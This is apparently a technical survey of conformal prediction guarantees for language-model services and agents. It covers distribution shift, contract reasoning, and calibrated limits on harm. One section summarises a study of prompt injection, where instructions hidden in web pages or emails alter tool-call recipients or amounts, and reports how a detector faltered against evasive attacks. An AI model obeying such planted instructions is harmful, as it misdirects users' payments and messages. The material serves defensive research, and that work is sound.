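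The error rate can still exceed α for a stretch of answers. By the same arithmetic, the excess over any window of K answers is exactly the fall in αₜ over the window, divided by Kγ. An error rate of 20% over 120 answers requires a fall of 0.24, which is possible after a run of easy questions has raised αₜ to about 0.24. In an extreme case, 450 hits in a row raise αₜ from 0.1 to 1, and the method can then miss 56 times in a row before it starts returning everything. A larger step size corrects faster but makes the sets fluctuate more.

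A method can also easily meet a guarantee on its long-run average error rate without being useful. For example, one that returns every possible answer to nine out of every ten customers and no answers to the tenth has an error rate of exactly 10%.

The update also requires feedback after each answer on whether the set contained a correct one, which the help service usually doesn't get. If customers report only half of the errors and the company counts all other answers as correct, the method brings the reported error rate to 10%, so the true rate settles near 20%.

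### Reweighting without labels

Two methods for language models avoid this need for feedback by using unlabelled prompts to estimate how traffic has changed. Lin and colleagues' domain-shift-aware conformal prediction first converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. It then trains a classifier to separate calibration prompts from a batch of new ones, and uses the classifier's output to calculate the weights.

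Even with embeddings, a new prompt can have a very high ratio, which would force the method to return every answer. Lin and colleagues therefore replace the new prompt's own weight with a fixed value, by default the largest weight in the calibration set. This keeps the sets finite and gives one threshold for the whole batch, but the exact guarantee that Tibshirani and colleagues proved for known ratios no longer applies. Lin and colleagues prove a bound like the one for fixed weights, with a loss that depends on unknown distances between score distributions. The loss is small if prompts with similar embeddings have similar scores. Scores may differ, however, for nearly identical questions about last year's kettle and this year's if the model has only read about last year's.

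In the 272 pairs of exam subjects on which ordinary calibration often fell short, the method raised median coverage for all 16 models. It helped most where ordinary calibration fell furthest short and changed little where coverage was already adequate. The prediction sets grew modestly. Shortfalls became fewer and smaller but did not disappear, although Lin and colleagues write that the method restores valid coverage. They compared the method only with ordinary conformal prediction, and only on multiple-choice questions.

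Conformal factuality deletes doubtful claims from an answer, but Mohri and Hashimoto warned that their guarantee may not hold if the inputs change drastically. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies weights to conformal factuality and updates them each time a prompt arrives, without needing any labeled claims after calibration. It runs several estimators of the ratio side by side over periods of different lengths and combines them according to how well each has done so far.

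The method assumes that the truth of the claims in a given answer to a given prompt doesn't change, and that no kind of prompt and answer becomes more than a fixed number of times as common. In principle this allows for a new answering model, as long as it doesn't write answers that the old one practically never wrote. A longer warranty would violate the first assumption, unless the prompt includes the updated manual page. Hu and colleagues also assume that the true ratio is exactly the exponential of a weighted sum of text features.

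Under these assumptions, the difference between α and the average share of answers that still contain a false claim is at most of the order of

max( (V/T)^(2/3), T^(−1/2) ) + n^(−1/2)

up to logarithmic factors. T is the number of prompts so far, n the size of the calibration set, and V the total amount by which the distribution has moved from one prompt to the next. Hu and colleagues conclude that the difference vanishes as T and n grow. This holds if the distribution changes less and less per prompt. If it keeps moving at a constant rate, V/T doesn't shrink and neither does the bound.

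They simulated shifts by gradually changing the mix of test questions over 2,000 steps. The table shows the share of answers without a false claim (the target was 90%) and the share of claims each method kept.

| Method | Medical answers: no false claim | Medical answers: claims kept | Biographies: no false claim | Biographies: claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 81.1% | 91.2% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
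| Thresholds by group | 94.0% | 38.9% | 72.4% | 91.0% |
| CoFact | 89.5% | 71.5% | 89.6% | 74.8% |

Thresholds set by group should tolerate any change in the mix of those groups. Their 72.4% result on biographies suggests that the simulated shift changed the prompts in ways the groups didn't capture, or that the groups were a poor choice for this test.

Hu and colleagues also evaluated CoFact on real prompts from users of a chatbot, calibrating on the earlier half and testing on the later half. CoFact fell short of the target during the first 50 of roughly 350 test prompts and came close to it after about 150. The fixed threshold fell short throughout. CoFact's early shortfall is compatible with the theorem, which concerns only the average over time.

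### Weights and feedback together

PromptShift-CRC combines both ideas. It weights past prompts by their similarity to the current one, relies more on recent prompts when no past prompt is similar, and corrects the working error rate after every answer, as adaptive conformal inference does. It therefore needs a risk score between 0 and 1 for each answer after the answer is given.

Opoku and Banahene measured what the weights contribute. The long-run guarantee holds for any choice of weights, so average coverage can't show whether they help. They therefore measured the error rate just after each shift, with a target of 10%. On simulated data, this rate was 9.0% for the full method, 21.4% without the correction step, and 8.8% for a plain adaptive method that used only a short window of recent examples.

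A test with real text gave similar results. A small model continued 4,000 prompts, and a classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation. The sequence shifted between more and less toxic prompts. After shifts, a fixed threshold had an error rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.5% for PromptShift-CRC and 9.3% for a plain adaptive method with a long window. When the thresholds were equally strict, the average difference between PromptShift-CRC and the plain adaptive methods was at most 0.55 percentage points in every setting. A published adaptive method that runs several step sizes at once did as well or better in most settings.

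On exam questions, the weights had little to correct. The median risk varied from 0.10 to 0.55 between subject areas, but the 90th percentile, which sets the threshold, varied only from 0.955 to 0.980. Large changes in the prompts can therefore leave the threshold almost unchanged, though this result comes from a small model that answered only 60.5% of the questions correctly.

PromptShift-CRC's remaining advantage is practical. Plain adaptive methods did best with a short window on the simulated data and a long one on the toxicity data, and an operator can't know in advance which to choose. PromptShift-CRC avoided the worst choice in every setting. But for a company with reliable feedback, most of the benefit comes from the correction step.

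### Guarantees at every moment

If a hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail a check, a good average next year doesn't make up for a bad first thousand answers. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) aim to bound the error rate among released answers for a single service at every moment. Their method works with models that the operator keeps training during use, which makes the data far from exchangeable.

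An ordinary statistical test is valid for a number of examples fixed in advance. An operator who repeats it every day and stops at the first good result will eventually pass a bad system by chance. With the betting test that Kotte used for calibration, the gambler's wealth on a bad threshold has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ, so the operator can check after every answer and stop at any time.

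Khosravi and Huo run such a bet for each of 15 candidate confidence thresholds. A verifier, which is a fixed program such as a dosage check, passes or fails every proposed answer. A pass raises the wealth of each threshold that would have released the answer, and a fail lowers it. The system then uses the most permissive threshold whose wealth has reached the required level, and releases nothing until one has.

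With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error rate among released answers then stays below α plus a margin at all times. The margin shrinks as the number of released answers grows. Some margin is unavoidable, since, as Kotte argued, the very first answer may be wrong. The guarantee doesn't need exchangeability, but it has three conditions of its own:

- The operator fixes the model and the confidence score for each round before seeing that round's verdict.
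- A stricter threshold never has a higher error rate than a more permissive one. Khosravi and Huo adjust the scores on separate data to bring this about.
- The error rates drift by no more than a budget that the operator states in advance, and that budget adds to the margin.

The method can take a long time to release anything. It tests 15 thresholds, so each must reach a wealth of about 247 when δ is 0.1, compared with 10 if there were only one. Under the published betting formula, that takes about 450 correct answers in a row for a 10% target and about 2,000 for a 5% target. Yet Khosravi and Huo report that, on 1,055 school mathematics questions with a 5% target, the system released 72% of answers. Either the test repeated the same questions, as their experiments with continued training did, or the software places larger bets than the formula does.

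Across eight collections of questions, the method never exceeded its target error rate in 480 test runs. A harder test ordered the questions in ways meant to break the guarantee, with ten runs for each of 16 combinations of dataset, order and target. The table counts the combinations in which the error rate among released answers exceeded the target in at least one run, and those in which the method never released an answer.

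| Method | Exceeded the target | Released nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Fixed weights | 12 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Release everything | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The abstract describes the method as the only one of ten that stayed valid and kept answering in every test, but the paper's results for these 16 combinations contradict the claim that it kept answering. Refusing can be the right decision if no threshold is safe, but the summary doesn't show how many of the nine cases had no safe threshold. The adaptive method's failures don't contradict its guarantee, which covers only the long-run average.

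The method needs the verifier's verdict on withheld answers as well as released ones. If the verifier can check each answer before release, the operator can withhold every answer that fails, and the error rate is zero without any statistics. The method is useful when verdicts arrive only after the decision, or when checking every answer would take too many resources. Khosravi and Huo treat the second case in a variant. They leave verifiers that make mistakes, such as a language model acting as judge, to future work, so the method does not yet cover most free-text answers.

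### The promises compared

| Method | Assumption in place of exchangeability | Feedback needed in use | Exact promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust threshold | Independent examples, and a distribution within a stated distance of the calibration distribution | None | Coverage of at least 1 − α, averaged over prompts and calibration sets |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Correct answers to given prompts follow the same distribution, and the ratio of new to old prompt frequencies is known | None if the ratio is known, otherwise many unlabelled prompts | The same |
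| Thresholds by group | Only the mix of groups defined in advance changes | None | The same, for every mix of those groups |
| Fixed weights | None for the bound, but it is useful only if heavily weighted examples resemble the new one | None | Coverage of at least 1 − α minus a weighted average of unknown distances |
| Domain-shift-aware conformal prediction | The same, with prompts of similar meaning having similar scores | A batch of unlabelled new prompts | The same kind of bound, with weights estimated from the prompts |
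| CoFact | The truth of claims in a given answer is unchanged, and the ratio is bounded and follows the assumed formula | Unlabelled prompts and answers as they arrive | The average share of answers with a false claim approaches α if the shift slows down |
| Adaptive conformal inference | None | Whether each set contained a correct answer | The average error rate over T answers is within (max(α, 1 − α) + γ)/(Tγ) of α |
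| PromptShift-CRC | None | The risk of each answer | The same |
| Conformal Selective Acting | Stricter thresholds never err more often, and drift stays within a stated budget | A correct verdict on every proposed answer | With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error rate among released answers is at most α plus a shrinking margin and the drift budget, at every moment |

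## Reading a conformal guarantee as a contract

Each method in the last comparison pairs an assumption with a promise, which is also the form of a contract. For split conformal prediction, the pair is:

- A: the new prompt and its correct answer are exchangeable with the calibration examples.
- G: the prediction set contains a correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − α.

In the help service, the drafter assumes that at least one of the retrieved pages answers the question, which is true or false on each run. The conformal assumption is about where prompts come from, so no single run can show whether it holds. A single miss doesn't break the guarantee, because the contract allows some misses. In both respects the conformal contract resembles the chance constraints of Li, Nuzzo and colleagues.

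Delahaye and Caillaud also make a distribution part of the contract. If prompts follow that distribution, the coverage of a fixed threshold is a satisfaction level in their sense. But their contract has to specify the distribution, whereas a conformal method needs only examples drawn from it. This makes a conformal contract easy to produce but hard for a buyer to use, because the buyer can't tell from "90% coverage" whether the calibration prompts resemble their own. The supplier therefore has to deliver the calibration set, or an account of how it was collected, as part of the assumption A.

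Choosing the distribution can also be a matter of judgment. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) reviews monitors that predict whether a machine is about to violate a safety rule. The goal is to minimize a monitor's error rate for an assumed distribution over the machine's states, which may be uniform or may reflect the states the machine actually visits. Suppose a monitor errs on 1% of uniformly drawn states, and all the errors fall in a region near obstacles that contains 5% of the states. The monitor then errs on 20% of the states in that region, so a vehicle that spends half its time there gets a wrong prediction 10% of the time.

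### Good on average, bad for some

A service whose sets contain a correct answer for 99% of the easiest nine-tenths of its prompts, and for 9% of the rest, has a marginal coverage of

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.90

The service meets its 90% contract, but a customer who asks only difficult questions gets a set with a correct answer one time in eleven. An ordinary contract doesn't permit this, because it requires G for every input in A. The probabilistic version by Hampus and Nyberg doesn't permit it either, because it requires the bound for each input separately, so this service could promise at most 9%.

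In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor who gives each patient a range for the effect of a drug. If the ranges have 95% marginal coverage, they could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as the older patients' ranges are right often enough to keep overall coverage at 95%. They remark that no patient is comforted by knowing that someone else's prediction was very accurate.

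### Why coverage for every prompt is out of reach

Conditional coverage would solve this problem. But a calibration set contains almost no information about any one prompt, so no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every prompt and every distribution without returning nearly useless sets.

Suppose a particular prompt makes up a share q of all prompts, and the calibration set has n examples. Imagine two worlds that differ only in the correct answer to this prompt, which in the second world is some other answer y. The calibration data can differ between the two worlds only if they include the prompt, which has a probability of at most nq. Otherwise the method returns the same set in both. In the second world, that set must contain y with a probability of at least 1 − α. In the first world it must therefore contain y, which is wrong there, with a probability of at least

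1 − α − nq

This applies to every possible answer y, so with 1,000 calibration examples, a 90% target and a prompt that occurs once in a million, each answer must be in the set at least 89.9% of the time. For a four-option question, the set then contains about 3.6 options on average, as many as random scores would give.

Barber and colleagues credit the original result to Vovk (2012) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014). Their version covers numerical answers and prompts that never repeat exactly, and it shows that the intervals have infinite expected length. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) traces the impossibility result back to the 2005 book by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer.

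The argument does not apply to prompts that come up often, because nq is then large, so a company can calibrate separately for its most frequent question. It also covers only methods that must work for every distribution. A developer who assumes that similar prompts have similar scores can do better with enough data, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to achieve. They required coverage of at least 1 − α for every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of all prompts, so only smaller subgroups could have lower coverage. One way to do this is to calibrate the ordinary method for a marginal coverage of 1 − αδ. For 95% coverage in every subgroup of at least 10%, that means 99.5% coverage overall, which takes at least 199 calibration examples and generally produces very large sets. Their main theorem shows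 that no method can do substantially better, and the only variations occasionally return an empty set.

The factor αδ is easiest to understand when every question has exactly one right answer. The questions that a fixed threshold misses then form a group with zero coverage. Adding other questions can bring this group up to 10% of the total. For the enlarged group to have 95% coverage, the misses can be at most 5% of it, or 0.5% of all questions. "Every subgroup" includes groups that nobody could describe in advance, such as the questions that the method gets wrong.

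### Coverage for stated groups

The promise becomes feasible if the developer has to name the groups first. If the groups don't overlap, as with warranty and repair questions, the developer sets a separate threshold for each one from its own calibration examples. The rank argument then applies within each group, so the company gets one contract per group, each with that group's distribution as its assumption.

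Groups often overlap, because a question can be about repairs, come from a business customer and be in Spanish. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold, with a small correction, for every sufficiently large group that contains the new prompt, and use the most cautious one. This guarantees coverage for each group, though a prompt that belongs to one difficult group gets a large set even if the prompt itself is easy.

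The developer can't name as many groups as they like, and the limit depends on how flexibly the groups can divide up the prompts. Barber and colleagues measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can split in every possible way. If almost every collection of 2n + 2 points can be split this way, where n is the number of examples, the developer must again calibrate for 1 − αδ. If the VC dimension is far below δn/log²n, the prediction sets are close to the best that this type of method can produce.

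With 1,000 examples and groups of at least 10%, δn/log²n is about 2, so the second result covers only very simple collections of groups. Suppose a company wanted coverage on each side of every possible linear boundary through 384-dimensional embeddings, the kind Lin and colleagues used to compare prompts. That collection has a VC dimension of 385, and δn/log²n reaches 385 only at about 700,000 examples. This figure is rough because the theorem contains an unspecified constant, but it suggests that companies will have to settle for a short list of groups.

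### A separate limit for each part of a tool call

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, July 2026) applies this idea to agents. An agent sends an email or makes a payment by issuing a tool call, a structured command with named fields such as recipient, amount and message. The paper considers attackers who hide instructions in web pages or emails that the agent reads. Outside text may legitimately influence the body of an email, but it should never determine the recipient. The paper counts a field as violated if outside text changed it against the user's intent, and its goal is to limit how often the system lets violated fields through.

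Each field has a role, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command or content. If a role makes up a share p of all fields, a method that limits violations to α over all fields together can still allow a violation rate as high as α/p for that role. Target fields make up about 12% of fields in their data, so a 1% limit overall permits a rate of about 8% for targets. A method that uses only the overall rate has to keep it to αp to guarantee α for one role. Barber and colleagues found the same requirement for subgroups.

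Rahman and colleagues therefore apply conformal risk control to each role separately. A detector scores each field by how much more closely it resembles the outside text than the user's own instructions. For each role, they choose the most permissive threshold at which

(violated fields let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration fields with that role. Fields that score above the threshold are blocked or replaced with a trusted value.

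They tested this on recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from two collections of simulated attacks. The table gives averages over the six models. An attack succeeds if it changes any high-risk field and the change gets through.

| Method | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when the system rejects flagged calls | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
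| No defense | 39.7% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Conformal limit for the whole call | 6.0% | 27.4% | 16.4% |
| Fixed threshold for each field | 2.1% | 27.2% | 6.6% |
| Conformal limit for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 30.6% |

The method by role stopped every attack, but the agents completed fewer than a third of the tasks they completed without a defense. If the system restored flagged fields to trusted values instead, they completed 25.2%. The comparison with the whole-call method is uneven because that method had a 10% limit, while the method by role had a 1% or 2% limit for targets. In a separate test with a 1% target limit for all methods, four ways of setting a single threshold either let violations through in up to 21.2% of target fields or cut completed tasks to as little as 0.4% for one model. The method by role kept violations between 0.0% and 0.3%. That test used a detector with access to the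 attackers' text, which no real service would have.

The threshold is strict partly because the calibration sets are small. For one model, the target role had only 145 calibration fields. With a 1% limit, not even one violated calibration field can be let through, because (1 + 1)/146 is about 1.4%. The threshold therefore has to be below the lowest suspicion score among the violated calibration fields.

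Credentials were rarer still. No model had more than 22 credential fields for calibration, and a 1% limit requires at least 99. Rahman and colleagues pool credentials with targets and commands, and acknowledge that the certificate then applies only to the pool as a whole. If credentials made up 5% of the pool, a 1% limit for the pool would permit a 20% rate for credentials.

The guarantee assumes that fields within each role are exchangeable, and its high-confidence version assumes that they are independent, but fields from the same run may be related. It also doesn't cover an agent that calls the wrong tool or leaves out a step. When attackers avoided leaving the planted value verbatim in the text, one detector did worse than chance. Recalibrating on labelled examples of the new attacks kept violations within the limit, but only by blocking or changing 84% of harmless fields.

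### Contracts over sets of distributions

Hampus and Nyberg's theory describes a component's behavior as a probability distribution over histories, and a specification as a set of such distributions. The same step suits the assumption of a conformal contract. Let A be a set of distributions over prompts and their correct answers, and let G limit the error rate for the worst of them:

P(component M makes an error) ≤ ε for every distribution P in A

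In ordinary conformal prediction, the set A contains only the calibration distribution. With group thresholds, A contains every mix of the stated groups, and with a robust threshold, it contains every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration distribution. The choice of A matters a great deal for the service with 99% coverage on easy prompts and 9% on difficult ones.

| Distributions in A | Worst case in A | Coverage the service can promise |
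|---|---|---|
| The calibration mix only | 10% difficult prompts | 90% |
| Mixes with up to 20% difficult prompts | 20% difficult prompts | 81% |
| Mixes with up to 50% difficult prompts | 50% difficult prompts | 54% |
| Every mix | Only difficult prompts | 9% |

If A contains every possible distribution over a set of prompts, the worst distribution always gives the prompt that the component handles worst. The contract then requires the bound to hold for each prompt, as Hampus and Nyberg's definition does. An average promise is therefore the same kind of contract as a per-input promise, but with a smaller A.

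Refinement has its usual meaning here. A contract (A′, ε′) refines (A, ε) if A′ includes every distribution in A and ε′ is no larger than ε. A component that satisfies the refining contract also satisfies the original, because its error rate is at most ε′ on every distribution in A. A lower error rate on a different distribution is not enough. If a supplier promises at most 1% errors on last year's prompts and a company needs at most 10% on this year's, the supplier's contract doesn't refine the company's when the prompt distribution has changed.

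However, a stricter error rate can sometimes make up for a stronger assumption. Suppose the company needs an error rate of at most 10% for every mix in which repair questions make up between 20% and 30%, and a supplier promises 5% at a mix of exactly 20%. This is not a refinement by the definition, because the supplier assumes more. But even if all the errors are on repair questions, the component fails on 25% of those, so its overall error rate is 7.5% when repairs reach 30%. The supplier's component therefore meets the company's contract as long as the distribution of questions within each group stays the same. A promise of 8% would not be enough, because the rate could then reach 12%.

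Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend such contracts for machines that contain large learned models. They list distribution shift among the assumptions a supplier should document and calibration among the expected properties. They stress that the documentation alone is not a guarantee, and that a component should report "unknown" when its assumptions fail. A component can't detect from one prompt that an assumption about distributions has failed, so someone has to keep checking samples of recent prompts.

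### Connecting two conformal stages

Suppose the help service's drafter now returns several drafts per question, calibrated so that the set lacks an acceptable draft at most 5% of the time. The checker then deletes drafts that seem unsupported. It has a calibrated threshold too, so that it deletes every acceptable draft in a set at most 5% of the time. If α₁ and α₂ are the two error limits,

P(no acceptable draft reaches the customer) ≤ α₁ + α₂

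which is 10% here. Like the Fréchet–Hoeffding lower bound, this holds however the two kinds of failure depend on each other.

The sum is valid only if α₂ holds for the drafts the drafter sends. Suppose the checker's supplier calibrated it on a sample in which 80% of sets contained short drafts and 20% contained long ones. The checker loses the acceptable drafts in 2.5% of the short sets and 15% of the long ones, or 5% overall. If the company's drafter writes long drafts for 60% of questions, this loss rate rises to 10%, and the whole service can fail on 15% of questions.

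To avoid this, the company can calibrate the drafter first, keep its threshold fixed, run it on new labelled prompts, and calibrate the checker on the resulting drafts. The prompts have to be new because the drafter's threshold was fitted to the old ones, so the drafter's sets for the old prompts are not exchangeable with its sets for future prompts.

This loses one of the main advantages of contracts. In the exact version, the company could install any drafter whose contract refined the old one without re-examining the checker. With a checker calibrated on a single distribution, even a better drafter can invalidate the checker's error rate, because it writes different drafts. The company can recover some of the advantage by giving the checker separate thresholds for short and long drafts. The 5% limit then holds for any mix of the two, and the company can replace the drafter as long as the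 new one's contract guarantees that its short and long drafts resemble those in the calibration data.

A filter between the stages also changes what the checker receives. Suppose the company sends single drafts straight to customers and passes only the larger sets, 30% of the total, to a checker that it calibrated on all sets. Larger sets tend to come from harder questions, so the checker's losses may be concentrated there. If all the losses allowed by the 5% limit fall in the larger sets, the checker loses 5/30, or 17%, of the sets it receives. The limit over all questions still holds, because removing cases can't add to the checker's losses. The limit may not hold if a stage edits the drafts. If it deletes doubtful claims, for example, the checker receives shortened texts that were not in its calibration data, and the 5% limit doesn't apply to them.

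### Calibrating whole runs

The alternative is to calibrate the connected system as one component. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this for robots that carry out spoken or written instructions in several steps. In its method, KnowNo, a language model proposes four next actions, and the software adds a fifth option for "none of these". The model gives each option a probability, and only options that pass a conformal threshold remain. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

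Because each action changes what the robot sees next, Ren and colleagues treat a whole plan as one calibration example and score it by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step. They set a single threshold from 400 such plans and apply it at every step.

The guarantee still holds when a deployed robot can make mistakes, even though the calibration plans only record what the robot sees when every earlier step was correct. As long as each set contains the correct action, either the robot carries it out or the person picks it, so the run stays on the path that the calibration covered. The first set without the correct action already counts as a failure of the plan, so what happens afterwards doesn't affect the guarantee.

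Ren and colleagues also wanted a guarantee for their particular calibration set, since a robot uses one threshold for all its tasks. They used the known distribution of a threshold's true coverage to choose a stricter setting. With 400 calibration examples, guaranteeing 75% correct plans with 99% confidence requires calibrating for about 80%.

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, but the model was given only some of them. The target was 75%.

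| Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps on which the robot asked for help | Trials in which it asked at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| A rule based on uncalibrated probabilities | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Ren and colleagues tuned the uncalibrated rule to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans, so the table shows how much help each method needed. They write that KnowNo achieved the target precisely, but with 50 trials the true rate of correct plans could be anywhere from about 62% to 87%. The robot also asked for help in nearly every trial, so most of the reliability came from the person. The guarantee assumes this person always answers correctly.

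It also assumes that the robot perceives the objects correctly and carries out each action successfully. In a kitchen experiment with a target of 85%, 87% of plans were correct but the robot completed only 76% of tasks. The planner's contract held, but a contract for the whole robot would also have needed another component's error rate.

Calibrating whole runs avoids splitting the error limit across steps. If a developer calibrated each step of a five-step plan separately and added the error limits, keeping the total to 25% would require a 5% limit at each step. Whole-run calibration also accounts for any dependence between steps. But it requires labels for complete runs, which took Ren and colleagues about four hours for 400 examples, and a change to any part requires recalibrating everything. An overall error rate also doesn't show which part to improve. Whole-run calibration is probably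 the better choice for a system that changes rarely. Stage-by-stage calibration is more attractive when different suppliers provide the parts.

### Attaching evidence to contracts

Most systems will contain some parts that engineers can prove correct and others that they can only test. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, built a tool that combines both kinds of evidence. It is meant for machines such as cars and drones, with surroundings that engineers describe in a program that generates random scenarios. Each component has a contract (A, G), and each contract needs one of three kinds of evidence:

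- Simulated tests, which give a lower bound on the probability of meeting the contract, with a stated confidence.
- A formal proof that a computer has checked, which gives a probability of 1.
- An assumption that the user enters with a probability and a confidence, for example from a manufacturer's specification.

The tool then applies rules for combining contracts. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, their composition holds with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, the Fréchet–Hoeffding lower bound. Replacing a contract with one that it refines keeps the same probability bound. Both probabilities must refer to the same distribution of histories. The help service violated this requirement when it calibrated its checker on another company's drafts.

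The composition rule also multiplies the confidence levels, which assumes that the evidence is independent. But Vin and colleagues mention that one simulation can provide evidence for several contracts, which would not be independent. The correction is small, since two 99% confidence levels still give 98% without independence, instead of 98.01%.

In one example, an emergency braking system uses the median reading of three sensors. The radar is guaranteed to be accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser is guaranteed to be accurate without rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. A proof shows that the median is accurate whenever the radar and the laser both are. Their conditions both hold in 35% of scenarios, so the tool spends all its simulation time on the remaining 65%. After eight hours, it could guarantee that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%,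 compared with 91.55% from testing the whole system, both with 99.8% confidence.

In a drone example, the guarantee was 99.81% compared with 99.61%, so the possible failure rate was about half as high. This is roughly what we would expect if no simulated flight failed in either analysis. Proofs and assumptions covered 53% of the scenarios, which then didn't need testing, so the same simulation time was enough for about twice as many scenarios. The gain is real only if the sensors perform as their manufacturers specify.

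A conformal guarantee can enter such a framework as an assumption if it has a separate confidence level. KnowNo's guarantee of 75% correct plans with 99% confidence has the right form. Ordinary marginal coverage is not enough, because it averages over calibration sets and gives no confidence level for the particular set in use. The calibration examples also have to come from the same distribution as the simulated scenarios, and those scenarios have to resemble real use. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

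## Whether such guarantees can cover harmful behavior

A contract can promise to avoid harm in the same form in which it promises correct answers. The help service, for example, might promise that at most one reply in 1,000 gives dangerous advice about a faulty kettle. The case for trusting that promise rests on four premises:

1. People or programs can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones.
2. The company has enough labelled tests for the rate α it wants to promise.
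3. Future use is exchangeable with the tests.
4. The average rate of harm is what matters.

If the labels are right, the tests are sufficient and future use is exchangeable with the tests, conformal risk control keeps the expected rate of harm in use at or below α. Without the exchangeability assumption, this bound on a rate would not be a claim about safety. Harm is easier to control than error in one respect, because a system can usually avoid causing harm by doing nothing, so there is no minimum achievable risk like the one for sets of sampled answers.

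### Limiting harm with a calibrated threshold

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses conformal risk control to trade off helpfulness against harmlessness. A Primary model scores the possible replies for helpfulness alone, and the system keeps every reply that scores within λ of the top score. If only one reply remains, the system sends it. Otherwise a more cautious Guardian, which can be a model or a person, chooses among the remaining replies. A larger λ gives the Guardian more decisions, and the method sets λ to the smallest value that keeps the expected loss within a budget.

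They tested this on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has about 90,000 prompts, each with two replies graded for severity of harm from 0 (harmless) to 3. They kept the 3,552 prompts where the more helpful reply was also the more harmful one. GPT-4.1 served as the Primary. The Guardian was a rule that picked the reply with the lower grade, and the loss was the difference in severity between the chosen reply and the safer one. Over 30 random splits, the average loss stayed within every budget from 0.1 to 0.6. At the same average loss, the system chose the more helpful reply more often than a router that called the Guardian at random.

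The Guardian in this test could not make a mistake, because it read the severity grades from the dataset. The result therefore shows that the threshold uses a perfect judge efficiently. A model in that role would add errors. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method handles only a choice between listed options, and that free text would need a new loss function.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mathematics to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Before each step, a trained model estimates the risk of the proposed action, given the screen and the user's goal. The agent carries out actions whose estimated risk is at most a threshold τ. For the others, a second model asks the user to confirm, tells the agent to reconsider, or aborts. *CORA* sets τ with the formula that Rahman and colleagues applied to the fields of a tool call, but counts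 harmful steps instead of violated fields.

The limit α covers all proposed steps, including those the system holds back. Feng and colleagues write that with α = 1%, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. But if the system lets only a fifth of the proposed steps go ahead, up to 5% of those could be harmful.

They also built a benchmark, Phone-Harm, with 150 tasks designed to provoke harm and 150 ordinary ones. The table gives results on the harmful half. Goal achievement measures whether the system handled a whole task correctly, including by stepping in when it should.

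| System | Harm rate | Goal achievement | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.40% | 37.50% | 0.80% |
| AutoGLM, a phone agent, alone | 3.58% | 44.44% | 1.58% |
| AutoGLM with a language model as critic | 4.30% | 46.46% | 3.85% |
| CORA | 4.37% | 79.80% | 19.23% |

CORA handled many more tasks correctly than AutoGLM alone, but its harm rate was similar, not lower. Feng and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low harm rate to extreme caution or to runs that ended early. On ordinary tasks, CORA intervened needlessly only 0.42% of the time.

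Strictly speaking, the conformal guarantee doesn't cover this benchmark, because its tasks were deliberately written separately from the calibration data. A limit per step also allows much more harm per task. If the limit is 5%, the target used in tests of CORA's individual parts, and steps are independent, about 40% of ten-step tasks could include a harmful step.

### Who decides what is harmful

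The loss in Conformal Arbitrage is zero whenever the system picks the safer of two replies. If the replies have severity grades of 2 and 3, picking the grade-2 reply counts as no loss even though it is harmful, so even a loss budget of zero would permit harm.

CORA's labels also miss harm that builds up over several steps, such as an agent loosening one privacy setting after another, because the labellers judged each step from the screen, the goal and the action without seeing what happened next. Labelling this way does keep information from the future out of the training data. For large-scale testing, Feng and colleagues also supply a language model as judge, which they checked against human labels on part of the data.

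Some harms are hard to label even afterward. A reviewer may overlook a security hole in generated code, and reasonable people disagree about when advice becomes manipulation. One option is to narrow the guarantee G to events that anyone can recognize, such as a payment to an account the user didn't name. That makes the contract testable, but it covers only the listed events, and someone has to argue separately that the list is complete enough.

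Labeling mistakes weaken the guarantee by a calculable amount if they are stable. If the grader recognizes only a share s of the harmful outputs that get through, the true limit is α/s, so a grader that catches 60% raises a 1% limit to about 1.7%. As with wrongly accepted answers, a company can estimate s by having people check a sample. But the guarantee sets no limit on a kind of harm that neither the grader nor the people recognize.

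### How many tests a low rate takes

If harm occurs at a rate p, then n independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n. Conformal risk control needs about a third as many clean tests for the same bound, because its guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and has no confidence level.

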